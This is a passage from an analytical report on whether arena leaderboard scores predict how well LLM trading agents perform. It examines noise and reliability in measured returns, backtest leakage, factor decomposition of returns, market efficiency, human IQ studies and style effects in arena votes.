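| 0.95 | 0.7 | 37% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 75% |

The last column compares the luck that accounts do not share with the differences that Yu and colleagues observed. The 21 Sharpe ratios for stock trading have a variance of 0.40. If every pair of accounts had a correlation of 0.95, luck alone would produce a variance of about 0.25, leaving 0.15, or 37%, for lasting differences between the models. At a correlation of 0.90, luck would produce more than the observed variance.

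The remaining share is the ranking's reliability with respect to the choice of days. It could be anywhere from zero to 75% or more, depending on how closely the accounts moved together. Anyone with the daily returns could calculate it. Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, advise against using the standard formula to compare two Sharpe ratios, because it fails when extreme days are more common than in a normal distribution or when returns are correlated over time. They recommend resampling blocks of consecutive days, keeping the two accounts' returns for each day together, and calling the ratios different only if the resulting confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

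On Polymarket the Sharpe ratios ranged much more widely, from −5.26 to 2.38, so real differences between the models are more plausible there. But the formula works badly for contracts that can double or halve in value after one headline.

### Running the same model twice

An agent can also get different results on the same days because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Yu and colleagues ran each model only once per market, so their results can't show how large this effect was. Wang ran several models repeatedly and found that returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points across 54 pairs of runs with different seeds, the settings that fix the random elements of a run. Another 24 pairs with the same model, period and seed still differed by 5.4 points, though small changes to the code between those runs may explain some of that difference.

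Wang compares the 5.2-point average difference between seeds with the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models of 2026. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 5.2 also includes runs replayed on the turbulent markets of 2020 and 2022. For the 18 pairs from 2026 in Wang's list of runs, the average difference was 4.7 points.

The 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models, however, depends on one weak model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 8.1%, while Llama 3.2 3B, an old and very small model, lost 0.6% and made only a few trades. Without Llama, the gap was 5.7 points, not much more than the typical gap between two runs of the same model.

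The same list includes 16 runs from 2026 in which the model could not see company names or dates. Comparing the variation between models with the variation between runs of the same model gives a rough reliability estimate of about 0.2, meaning that about a fifth of the variation in returns was associated with which model was trading. Leaving out Llama lowers the estimate to zero. Both estimates are very uncertain with so few runs, but neither supports ranking models by single runs.

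A ranking can be repeatable on the same days and still change in another period. Wang's six models ranked quite differently in the three periods. The rank correlations between their average returns were −0.09 for 2026 and 2022, 0.37 for 2026 and 2020, and −0.14 for 2022 and 2020. One reason is that the market fell in 2022, which favored models that held fewer shares.

Comparisons between different tests point the same way, though they are weaker evidence. Four models took part in both Yu and colleagues' share test and the American part of AI-Trader:

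| Model | Return in LiveTradeBench | Rank | Return in AI-Trader | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +5.31% | 1 | +1.56% | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.63% | 2 | +3.11% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +2.46% | 3 | +8.39% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.10% | 4 | −0.06% | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so the rank correlation is 0.2. Four models are too few to establish much, and the two tests used different agent software, shares and trading hours. Still, GPT-5 ranked above DeepSeek-V3.1 in the first test and below it in the second, even though the tests overlapped for more than three weeks. LiveTradeBench's rankings for its two markets also hardly agreed, though the markets may require different skills.

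Fan and colleagues' three rankings agreed fairly well with one another, which is some evidence on the other side. But they covered only six models, so the confidence interval around the median correlation of 0.77 is wide, from −0.26 to 0.98.

### How noise hides a strong relationship

Low reliability makes any correlation look weaker than it is, an effect statisticians call attenuation. To calculate the size of the effect, suppose that each model's arena score $X$ is a true value $T_X$ plus a random error $E_X$, and that its trading return $Y$ is a true skill $T_Y$ plus a random error $E_Y$. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other.

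A correlation is a covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together, divided by the two standard deviations. Random errors leave the covariance unchanged, because on average they don't move with anything. But they do spread out the scores, which makes the standard deviations larger. The reliability $R_X$ is the share of the variance of $X$ that comes from true differences, so the standard deviation of $X$ is that of $T_X$ divided by $\sqrt{R_X}$. The same goes for $Y$. Putting these into the correlation gives

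$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{cov}(T_X, T_Y)}{\text{sd}(X)\,\text{sd}(Y)} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

Suppose arena scores have a reliability of 0.95, which is plausible for ratings based on thousands of votes, and trading returns have a reliability of 0.1. If the true correlation between arena score and trading skill is 0.8, the observed correlation will average 0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.1), or about 0.25. With 21 models, sampling error would push it down to 0.054 or lower in about one test out of five.

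Attenuation doesn't show that a strong relationship exists, though. Under the same assumptions, dividing the observed 0.054 by √(0.95 × 0.1) gives a corrected correlation of 0.18, with an interval from −1.3 to 1.5. That interval covers every possible correlation, from −1 to 1. If returns are that unreliable, the share test contains practically no information about whether arena scores predict skill.

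Attenuation also can't explain the −0.38 correlation on Polymarket, because random error pulls correlations towards zero and doesn't reverse their sign. The true relationship may be negative, sampling error may have produced the result, or the measurement errors may not have been random. For example, if highly rated models happened to prefer the same losing bets, their errors would be related to their arena scores.

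### Testing only the leading models

Testing only strong models also lowers the correlation, even if the link between ability and trading is unchanged. Suppose general ability has a correlation of 0.5 with trading returns across all language models. Ability then accounts for 25% of the variance in returns (0.5 squared), and other factors, mostly luck, account for the remaining 75%. If the total variance is 100 units, ability contributes 25 and the other factors 75. Among strong models whose abilities are half as spread out, ability would contribute only a quarter as much, or 6.25 units, while the other factors would still contribute 75. Ability would then account for 6.25/81.25 of the variance, or 7.7%, and the correlation would be 0.28.

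Yu and colleagues chose their 21 models partly for state-of-the-art performance on general benchmarks and partly for diversity in size and performance. This narrowed the range of ability, but not extremely, because the models included Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which were well behind the leaders by late 2025. Galanis's artificial markets included a wider range of models, which may be one reason why ability predicted profits there.

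The appropriate range of models depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to know whether general ability helps with trading should test weak models as well as strong ones. A bank choosing among the five best models on sale needs the correlation within that group. That correlation may well be close to zero even if a leaderboard correctly predicts that a model from three years ago would do worse.

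### What this means for someone choosing a model

Those who see a disconnect between benchmark rankings and trading performance can accept all of this and still reply that it makes little difference in practice, because a user receives the actual return, luck included. If returns depend mostly on luck, the leaderboard helps that user little, even if it correlates strongly with an underlying skill that no one can observe.

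For a single short period, this reply is largely right. In the example above, the true correlation is 0.8 and the observed one is 0.25. If a user picks two models at random from the list and chooses the higher-ranked one, that model will be the more skilful trader about 80% of the time but will earn the higher return only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In Yu and colleagues' share test, the models' returns had a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. With an observed correlation of 0.25, choosing a model with an arena score one standard deviation above the average would have raised the expected return by a third of a percentage point, or about $3 on the $1,000 account.

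The reply is weaker for anyone who trades for years or runs many accounts. A third of a point in 50 days is about 1.7 points a year, which would be a large advantage for a professional fund. Luck averages out over time, leaving the effect of skill, so the observed correlation for such a user would slowly rise towards the true one. The existing tests are too small to show whether such an advantage exists.

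### A test that could detect a relationship

Researchers usually want a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real relationship. By the Fisher formula, this takes about 33 independent models if the true correlation is 0.5 and about 89 if it is 0.3, assuming perfect measurements. With 21 models, the chance of detection is about 60% for a correlation of 0.5 and 25% for 0.3.

These numbers are much higher when returns are unreliable. The following figures assume that 10% of the variation in a single run's return comes from lasting skill, 10% from how well the model's style suited that period, and 80% from differences between runs of the same model. The first two add up to the reliability of 0.2 estimated from Wang's runs in 2026, but the even split between them is a guess. Arena scores again have a reliability of 0.95.

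| Trading test for each model | Reliability of average return | Models needed to detect 0.3 | Models needed to detect 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run in one period | 0.10 | about 920 | about 330 |
| Ten seeds in one period | 0.36 | about 260 | about 95 |
| Three seeds in each of 12 periods | 0.77 | about 120 | about 45 |

Even with unlimited seeds, a test in a single period would have a reliability of only 0.5 here, because every run would face the same market. Adding periods averages out luck from both the market and the seed. With 36 runs of each model, reliability is 0.77 if the runs cover 12 periods with three seeds each, and 0.45 if they all cover the same period.

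A workable design for a correlation of 0.5 would therefore have 45 models, 12 periods of 50 trading days and three seeds, or 1,620 accounts in total. Yu and colleagues ran 42. At one decision per trading day, the models would make 81,000 decisions, which is affordable for cheap models but expensive for the best ones. Time is a bigger obstacle, since running the 12 periods in a row would take almost two and a half years, and developers would withdraw many of the models before the end. Running four periods in each of three markets at once would take about ten months, but markets that rise and fall together provide less independent evidence, so the test would need more models or periods. A correlation of 0.3 would take about 120 models and 4,320 accounts, even before adding more to account for related markets.

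The models should range from weak to strong, with only a few from each developer, and all should use the same agent software. Researchers should record the arena scores before trading begins, so that later changes in the leaderboard can't affect the result. They should also publish every account's daily returns so others can measure how much luck the accounts shared.

Researchers can check the reliability by splitting the 12 periods into two halves and correlating the models' average returns in one half with those in the other. If that correlation is $h$, the reliability over all 12 periods is $2h/(1 + h)$. For example, if $h$ is 0.6, the reliability is 0.75.

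With this design, a result near zero would also be informative. If the observed correlation across 45 models were zero, the interval would run from −0.29 to 0.29. After correcting for a reliability of 0.77, this would be evidence against a true correlation stronger than about 0.34 in either direction.

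## Whether trading returns measure skill

Better tests would make the correlations more precise, but even a precise correlation with returns is useful only if returns reflect skill. Returns also reflect luck and any gains from holding shares while the market rose. In a backtest, returns can also be inflated if the software accidentally shows the model news that had not yet been published on the simulated date, or if the model's training data included what prices did next.

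Wang designed rta-bench-1, the backtest behind the repeated runs discussed above, to separate these parts. Six models from four developers managed a simulated $100,000, trading shares of 56 large American companies. The test covered three periods: January to November 2026, when the market rose; 2022, when it fell; and 2020, when it crashed and recovered. After every fifth trading day, each model received prices, technical indicators and up to three recent headlines per company, and returned its orders. The software filled these at the next morning's opening price and charged trading costs. A model could hold shares in at most ten companies, and could not borrow or bet on falling prices.

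Most models traded each period in two versions. The named version showed real company names and dates. The blind version replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescaled every price series to start at 100. There were 91 runs in all.

### News that arrives too early

A backtest should show the model only the news that existed when it made its decision. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date alone, which can show the model news from after the trade. Suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 4 p.m., the company announces record profits at 4:05, and the shares open at $104 the next morning. A backtest that matches by date pairs the announcement with the $100 closing price, so the model can buy at $100 and gain 4%, even though a real trader would have paid $104.

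Wang measured the effect on the 2026 data with a simple rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline says the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and bets against it after a miss or a cut. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade when headlines were matched by date and trades were made at closing prices, but lost 6.7 when headlines were timed to the minute and trades were made at the next opening price. All of the apparent profit came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed. Trades on those headlines seemed to earn 103 basis points each, while the other date-matched trades lost about 16 on average.

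Seeing the news early doesn't help a model unless it can also trade at the price from before the news. Wang let GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash read the evening's headlines before deciding, but still filled their orders at the next opening price. Their returns fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, which is within the margin of error.

Leaks are also easy to overlook. Wang's software looks for them by replaying a model's recorded answers on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the model saw up to that day changes, information about the future has leaked. Wang tested this check on 48 planted leaks. It missed 12, all in the 2026 runs, because the agents made no decisions on the days chosen for those runs. Once Wang moved the check to decision days, it caught all 48.

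Leaks can also occur when researchers set aside part of the data to check a strategy. According to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026), Everesteer tested AI agents on futures contracts and found that in 26 of 28 runs, picking the checking days at random made the agents look much better than they were. Each forecast covered the next 20 days, so a checking day shared most of its outcome with neighbouring days the agent had already studied. The inflation disappeared when the checking days came in chronological order.

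Tests on live markets, such as LiveTradeBench and AI-Trader, avoid this problem because the future hasn't happened yet.

### Models that remember the test period

A long backtest almost always includes dates before a model's training cutoff. Wang tested what models remember by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any market data, how particular shares had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real movements was 0.69. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For dates after the cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

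This memory didn't help the model much in the trading test. Its 20-day forecasts were no more accurate with real company names than without them. Across 43 pairs of runs, showing names and dates raised returns by an average of 1.3 points, but mostly because the models held more shares (their average beta was 0.21 higher).

Names can still change what a model does. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested trading agents on the companies in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares, with a benchmark called KTD-Fin. When Step-3.5-Flash saw only its own account and a list of real stock codes, it bought shares and lost a little money, but it kept its cash when the codes were invented and gave it no information about the companies. When it also received price data, one reason it gave for buying the drinks company Kweichow Moutai was that the company was a "liquor leader",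 which it could not have learned from prices.

Zhu and colleagues therefore hid both names and dates in their main comparison. To check that this worked, they asked ten models to identify the stock and date from the disguised data. The best model included the right stock in its five guesses only about 10% of the time, and no model got both the stock and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

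Memory could make general rankings look more useful than they are. In Wang's memory test for 2022, the correlation was 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B. If stronger models generally remember more, they could do better in a backtest on old data through memory alone, without being better at trading.

### How much of a return is exposure

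To separate market exposure from stock selection, Wang fitted a regression to the daily returns of each run:

$$r_t - r_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 S_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 W_t + e_t$$

The left side is the account's return above the risk-free rate on day $t$. $M$ is the S&P 500's return above the risk-free rate, $S$ is the return of small companies minus that of the S&P 500, $G$ is the return of the Nasdaq-100 minus that of the S&P 500, and $W$ is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Each $\beta$ is the account's exposure to one of these four returns. Alpha and the daily error $e$ make up the part of the account's return that the exposures don't explain. Leaked news or memory would raise alpha, so the method works only if a researcher has dealt with those first.

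None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. In the median run, exposure made up 78% of the return. This calculation uses absolute values, so if exposure earned 7 points and stock selection lost 2, exposure's share would be 7/9, or 78%.

These are the average returns in the blind runs, with two passive portfolios and a trading rule for comparison. The last column, calculated for this report, is the plain average of Wang's alphas for the three periods.

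| Account | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 | Average alpha per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% | +1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% | −2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% | −1.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% | −6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% | −1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% | +0.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% | |
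| Equal amounts of all 56 shares | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% | |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% | |

All six models beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022 and trailed it in 2026 because they kept a lot of cash. On an average day, they had 44% of their money in shares in 2022 and 57% in 2026. Ranking the models by alpha removes the effect of holding cash, but it doesn't produce a sensible order. Llama 3.2 3B comes second, although it often bought a single stock and held it.

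The lack of significant alphas is only weak evidence that no individual model had skill. An alpha estimated from one year of daily returns had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points, so a model would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to be statistically significant, which few professional investors come close to achieving. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these models as a group are unlikely to have had any useful skill at choosing shares.

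Wang also reports that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent, which is true for 2020 and 2026. In 2022, however, the rule lost 5.9% and did worse than five of the six models. It was the best of five rules that Wang tried, and an investor could not have known in advance which one to pick. In 2026 the other four returned between −6.5% and 4.9%, less than most of the models. Both the rule and the equal-weight portfolio also benefited because the list of stocks included only companies still among the largest in 2026.

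Wang tested six models, ranging from very small to mid-sized, and each made its decision in a single call without tools. The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of a top-tier model, because a stronger model might have found profits that these missed.

### Skill at choosing shares

Individual trades give more evidence than yearly returns, because one run contains up to a few hundred of them. Wang compared the stock in each of 9,101 purchases and sales with the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days. The average trade lost 0.10% relative to the fund, which is indistinguishable from zero. The stocks that agents bought did slightly better than the fund, but the stocks they sold beat it by 0.32%, so the agents tended to sell too early.

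In another test, Wang replaced the stock in every trade with a random one from the same industry, keeping the day and direction the same, and repeated this 1,000 times. A run whose stock picks were no better than random would rank, on average, at the 50th percentile of these alternatives. The 91 runs ranked at the 54th percentile on average. Seven were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected by chance in each group.

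Zhu and colleagues tested ten models that they describe as frontier models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which partly fills the gap in Wang's study. The agents traded from January 2024 to April 2026, or 548 trading days, with names and dates hidden. They could look up prices and indicators but had no news. To break down the returns, Zhu and colleagues ran a regression across all the shares on each day:

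$$r_i = f_0 + \sum_k x_{ik} \lambda_k + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the return of stock $i$, $f_0$ is the part of that return common to all stocks that day, $x_{ik}$ measures how strongly the stock belongs to style $k$, such as high volatility, and $\lambda_k$ is the return that style earned. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to the stock. An agent's selection alpha is the sum of these remainders, weighted by how much of each stock it held. The index gained 36.9% over the period.

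| Model | Total return | Market part | Style part | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
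| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

Five of the ten models beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection alpha, and it was barely above zero. The components of return, including selection alpha, don't add up to the total, partly because the total is the median of several runs and the components are averages. The gap is hardest to explain for GPT-5.5, whose components add up to only 36.9, so its selection alpha is less reliable than those of the other models.

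In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the ten models' returns differed mainly because of selection alpha, which varied by 78 points, compared with 17 for returns from style exposure and 13 for returns from market exposure. Zhu and colleagues conclude that returns come mainly from market and style exposure and overstate skill. This is right about the size of the returns but not about the differences between models, which matter more for a ranking. The ranking by selection alpha is also close to the ranking by return, with a rank correlation of 0.83 in their own figures, although they write that it "diverges sharply".

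So in this test, returns did partly reflect each model's choices, mostly by showing which models chose badly. If the errors were about as large as in Wang's American runs, a selection alpha over 548 days would have a standard error of roughly 11 points. By that rough estimate, the top six models are hard to tell apart, but the bottom four did clearly worse. Those four also traded the most, which suggests that trading costs or hasty switching explain some of their poor results. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came sixth and seventh by selection alpha, behind the smaller Step-3.5-Flash.

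A model that can forecast which shares will do better may still not make money. In Quant-Arena, models write programs that score 3,042 Chinese shares every day. Qian and colleagues measured how well each program's scores matched the returns that followed. Across 38 combinations of model and reasoning effort, this measure had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with profit in 2024. GLM-5.3 made above-average forecasts and lost 7.8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort had no measurable forecasting skill and earned 4.4%.

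The mismatch arises because the forecasting measure covers all 3,042 shares, but the portfolio holds only the 75 with the highest scores. For most of the models, shares in the second or third tenth of the ranking earned the most, and those at the very top earned less. A model could therefore rank shares fairly well overall and still not buy the ones that earned the most.

### Timing the market

Some market exposure may reflect skill. A model that holds shares while the market rises and cash while it falls has made good decisions, even if it has no skill at picking individual stocks.

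The agents in Wang's study timed the market badly during the 2020 crash. At the market's peak on 19 February, they had 69% of their money in shares on average. They sold as prices fell, cutting this to 14% by the low on 23 March. At the end of June, after most of the recovery, they were back to only 42%.

GPT-6 Astra did better in Quant-Arena, where it had the highest score of the nine models because of timing. Its first three programs ignored the state of the market, and the feedback showed losses in both 2022 and 2023. The fourth and fifth bought shares only if the typical stock had risen over both the past five and past 20 trading days. In 2024 this rule kept the account in cash until 28 February, by which time the market had fallen almost 30% and begun to recover.

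The same rule then kept Astra out of the market for much of the recovery. Astra held cash on 75% of the year's trading days and gained 10.7%, while the market gained 17.1%. Its high score reflects steady returns and good forecasts as well as total return. The score also depends mostly on one decision about one fall in prices. At its three lower effort settings, the same model stayed invested on nearly every day and was down between 18% and 26% at its worst point.

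GPT-6 Sol at medium effort beat the market in 2024 with a gain of 18.4%, although Qian and colleagues state in their abstract that no model did. One narrow win in 38 attempts is weak evidence of skill, but the comparison also put the models at a disadvantage because the market portfolio had no trading costs and the models' unused cash earned no interest.

### Why ability might not show up in returns

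According to the efficient-market hypothesis, share prices already reflect the information available to investors. If a company's shares look cheap after it announces good news, well-informed traders buy them until the price reflects the news. A model that processes the announcement later may interpret it correctly and still gain nothing by trading on it.

In the simplest version, the price $P$ equals the expected value of the share $V$, given all public information $I$. Whatever method a model uses to turn public information into a purchase, its expected gain is

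$$E[V - P \mid I] = E[V \mid I] - P = 0$$

If shares are fairly priced, picking them through careful analysis has the same expected gain, before costs, as picking them at random. Returns could then fail to separate the models even if their ability to reason about companies differed enormously. Real shares also earn a reward for risk, but any model can collect that by holding the market.

Wang's study of news in 2026 supports this explanation for large American companies. After news about earnings or company forecasts, stocks moved an average of 0.88% in the direction the news suggested, relative to the S&P 500 fund, by the end of the next trading day. More than half of that move, 0.54%, came in roughly the first hour. Someone who traded at the next opening price kept 0.16% after costs, which is indistinguishable from zero.

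The agents recognised important news. They bought shares in a company they didn't yet hold 7.9% of the time when it had good earnings or forecast news, 3.3% of the time when it had other good news, and 1.6% of the time when it had no good news. But they earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or gave each company another company's headlines. Their ability to read the news, which a general benchmark might measure quite well, therefore didn't noticeably raise their returns.

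The hypothesis can't be completely true, however. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay for research, and the information would never get into prices. Better-informed traders must therefore earn at least enough to cover the cost of their research. Share prices of small companies, which fewer professionals study, may also react more slowly to new information, and neither rta-bench-1 nor KTD-Fin includes these companies.

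Some results from the Chinese tests suggest that profitable trading was possible. Zhu and colleagues compared the language models with conventional forecasting programs trained on earlier market data. Six of the eight programs whose results they highlight beat the index. The best earned 86.6%, about the same as Qwen3.6-Plus, but its maximum drawdown was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen. In Quant-Arena, a private strategy called Kepler-1 gained 93% in 2024. Neither result is conclusive, because Zhu and colleagues did not break down the programs' returns into exposure and selection, and Kepler-1 belongs to Einsia AI, the company that runs Quant-Arena.

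Market efficiency also can't easily explain very poor results. If prices are fair, bad choices should cost little more than trading fees, yet Kimi-K2.6 lost 78 points through stock selection. Zhu and colleagues found that language models favoured volatile shares that had recently moved sharply, while the conventional programs preferred calmer ones. Market efficiency would explain why good models fail to make unusual profits, but weak models could still lose a lot of money in an efficient market, for instance by trading too often.

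### Intelligence and returns among human investors

Studies of people can help test this argument because they compare test scores with trading results over much longer periods. Ability clearly helps in artificial markets. In *What Makes a Good Trader?*, Corgnet, Desantis and Porter (2018) found that three abilities affected how well people traded in laboratory experiments. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, helped them draw statistical conclusions. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first impulse, protected them from common biases. The third was theory of mind, which here meant judging how much other traders' orders revealed about what they knew. Galanis found something similar when he let language models trade against one another.

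*Strategic Sophistication and Trading Profits* describes an experiment in which professional traders received private information and traded an asset over several rounds. The only significant predictor of their profits was their performance in a guessing game that tests how well players anticipate one another's reasoning. Cognitive ability did not predict the professionals' profits, although general intelligence did predict profits among students who played the same market.

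One possible explanation is that banks have already selected professional traders partly for ability, so the remaining differences may matter less than a feel for what others will do. The same narrowing of the range weakens correlations among leading AI models. However, only 56 professionals took part. With so few people, a correlation must be above about 0.26 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of intelligence.

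The best evidence from a real market comes from Finland, where nearly every young man takes an intelligence test during military service. *IQ and Stock Market Trading* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2011) matched these scores with official records of share ownership from 1995 to 2002. Most investors had taken the test years before they traded, so trading success could not have affected their scores.

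Investors in the top-scoring group, about 4% of the population, earned an average of 14.8% a year, 2.2 percentage points more than investors with below-average scores. The two groups had similar market and style exposure. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (t = 1.77), but it grew to 4.9 points and became significant when Grinblatt and colleagues gave more weight to days on which more of a group's members owned shares. Many lower-scoring investors had bought technology shares near the peak around 2000.

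An earlier version of this research, *Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2009), looked at the shares people had just bought. The top group's purchases from the previous day or two beat those of below-average scorers by about 11% a year, after controlling for wealth, age and the type of stock. The advantage faded within a month. Nobody could have earned 11% by copying these purchases, because that would have meant replacing the portfolio daily, and the typical gap between buying and selling prices was almost 1%. The result does show that the more intelligent investors chose better and that prices took some weeks to adjust. The final version, *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012), reports the same advantages in timing and stock selection, along with better prices on each trade.

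So general ability can affect returns in a real market, contrary to the strictest form of the efficient-market hypothesis. But the Finnish investors traded on a small exchange more than 20 years ago, mostly against other people. Language models now compete against professional firms that use fast computers and very likely language models of their own.

An effect as small as the Finnish one would be hard to detect in the existing AI tests. An advantage of 2.2 points a year amounts to about 0.4 points over 50 trading days. In LiveTradeBench's share test, returns had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, three times as much. Grinblatt and colleagues reached a t-statistic of 1.77 using almost eight years of data on whole groups of investors, whose individual luck largely averaged out. Over 50 days, the same comparison would have had an expected t-statistic of about 0.3.

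## Whether arena scores measure general reasoning

LiveTradeBench compares models' trading returns with their arena scores. Yu and colleagues treat the arena score as a measure of "general LLM ability", which assumes that people vote for the model that reasons better. But voters judge answers as soon as they read them. Someone who asks two models whether to buy Apple shares chooses between their explanations long before the share price shows which advice was better.

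*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that arena leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. That is a fair description of what a vote records, but arena scores could still indicate reasoning ability if the more persuasive answer is usually also the better-reasoned one.

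### What moves a vote

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models lower than many users expected. They added four features of style to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The formula for a vote between models A and B then becomes

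$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is how much voters reward that feature. For length, $z$ is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. An extra 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) therefore has a large effect on $z$ when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long, but almost none when they are 500 and 520.

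Suppose, for example, that $\gamma$ for length is 1 and a model's answers are typically one and a half times as long as its opponents'. Then $z$ is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2, and the model would win 55% of votes against an opponent of equal strength, which is equivalent to a lead of 35 arena points. In Arena's November list, 34 points separated the first model from the fifteenth.

In the real votes, length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Once Li and colleagues corrected for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. This brought the arena ranking closer to the rankings on exam-type benchmarks. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.0, Llama 3.1 405B 128.1 and Claude 3 Opus 126.7, all above GPT-4o-mini at 126.1, though Opus only slightly.

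In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Arena researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the correction to emojis and to how emotionally expressive an answer is, because newer models seemed more expressive than older ones.

Factual mistakes may lower an answer's rating surprisingly little. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The raters were not Arena voters, who ask their own questions and may know more about the subject.

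The style correction can also remove too much. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational, and that an answer may be long because it works through a problem step by step. In that case, correcting for length also removes some of the effect of reasoning. The correction also can't remove the effect of a trait that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone.

The arena scores in LiveTradeBench probably already included this correction. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned its search leaderboard to the uncorrected method on 26 August 2025, eight days into the trading test, because style affects votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This implies that the text leaderboard was using the corrected method. Length and formatting are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the correlation in shares was only 0.054.

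### The dispute over private tests and data

A model's arena score can also depend on how its developer uses the platform. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few companies could test several private versions of a model, publish the best score and withdraw the others. One company tested 27 versions before a release.

Publishing only the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner is usually one that had good luck. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, an arena score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would be expected to score about 14 points too high. After 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, it would be expected to score about 25 points too high.

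In its reply, Arena gives a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the advantage disappears as new votes come in after the release. It rejects a claim that private testing can add more than 100 points, saying that this number came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. Arena has the better argument about the size of the gain from luck, but 11 points could still move a model up four or five places near the top of the November list, where neighbours are two or three points apart.

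If the private versions really differ, the company releases the one that voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it believes a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But picking a model this way selects for votes, which makes the arena score a less reliable sign of anything else.

Unequal access to data raises the same concern. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data from Arena, 68 times the combined share of the leading academic and non-profit laboratories. To measure the effect of training on this data, the researchers trained models on different mixtures of arena conversations and other examples, keeping the total amount of training the same. A moderate share of arena data raised scores on a test called ArenaHard by 112% in relative terms, which would turn a score of 20% into 42%,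 but did little to improve performance on the other tasks they examined.

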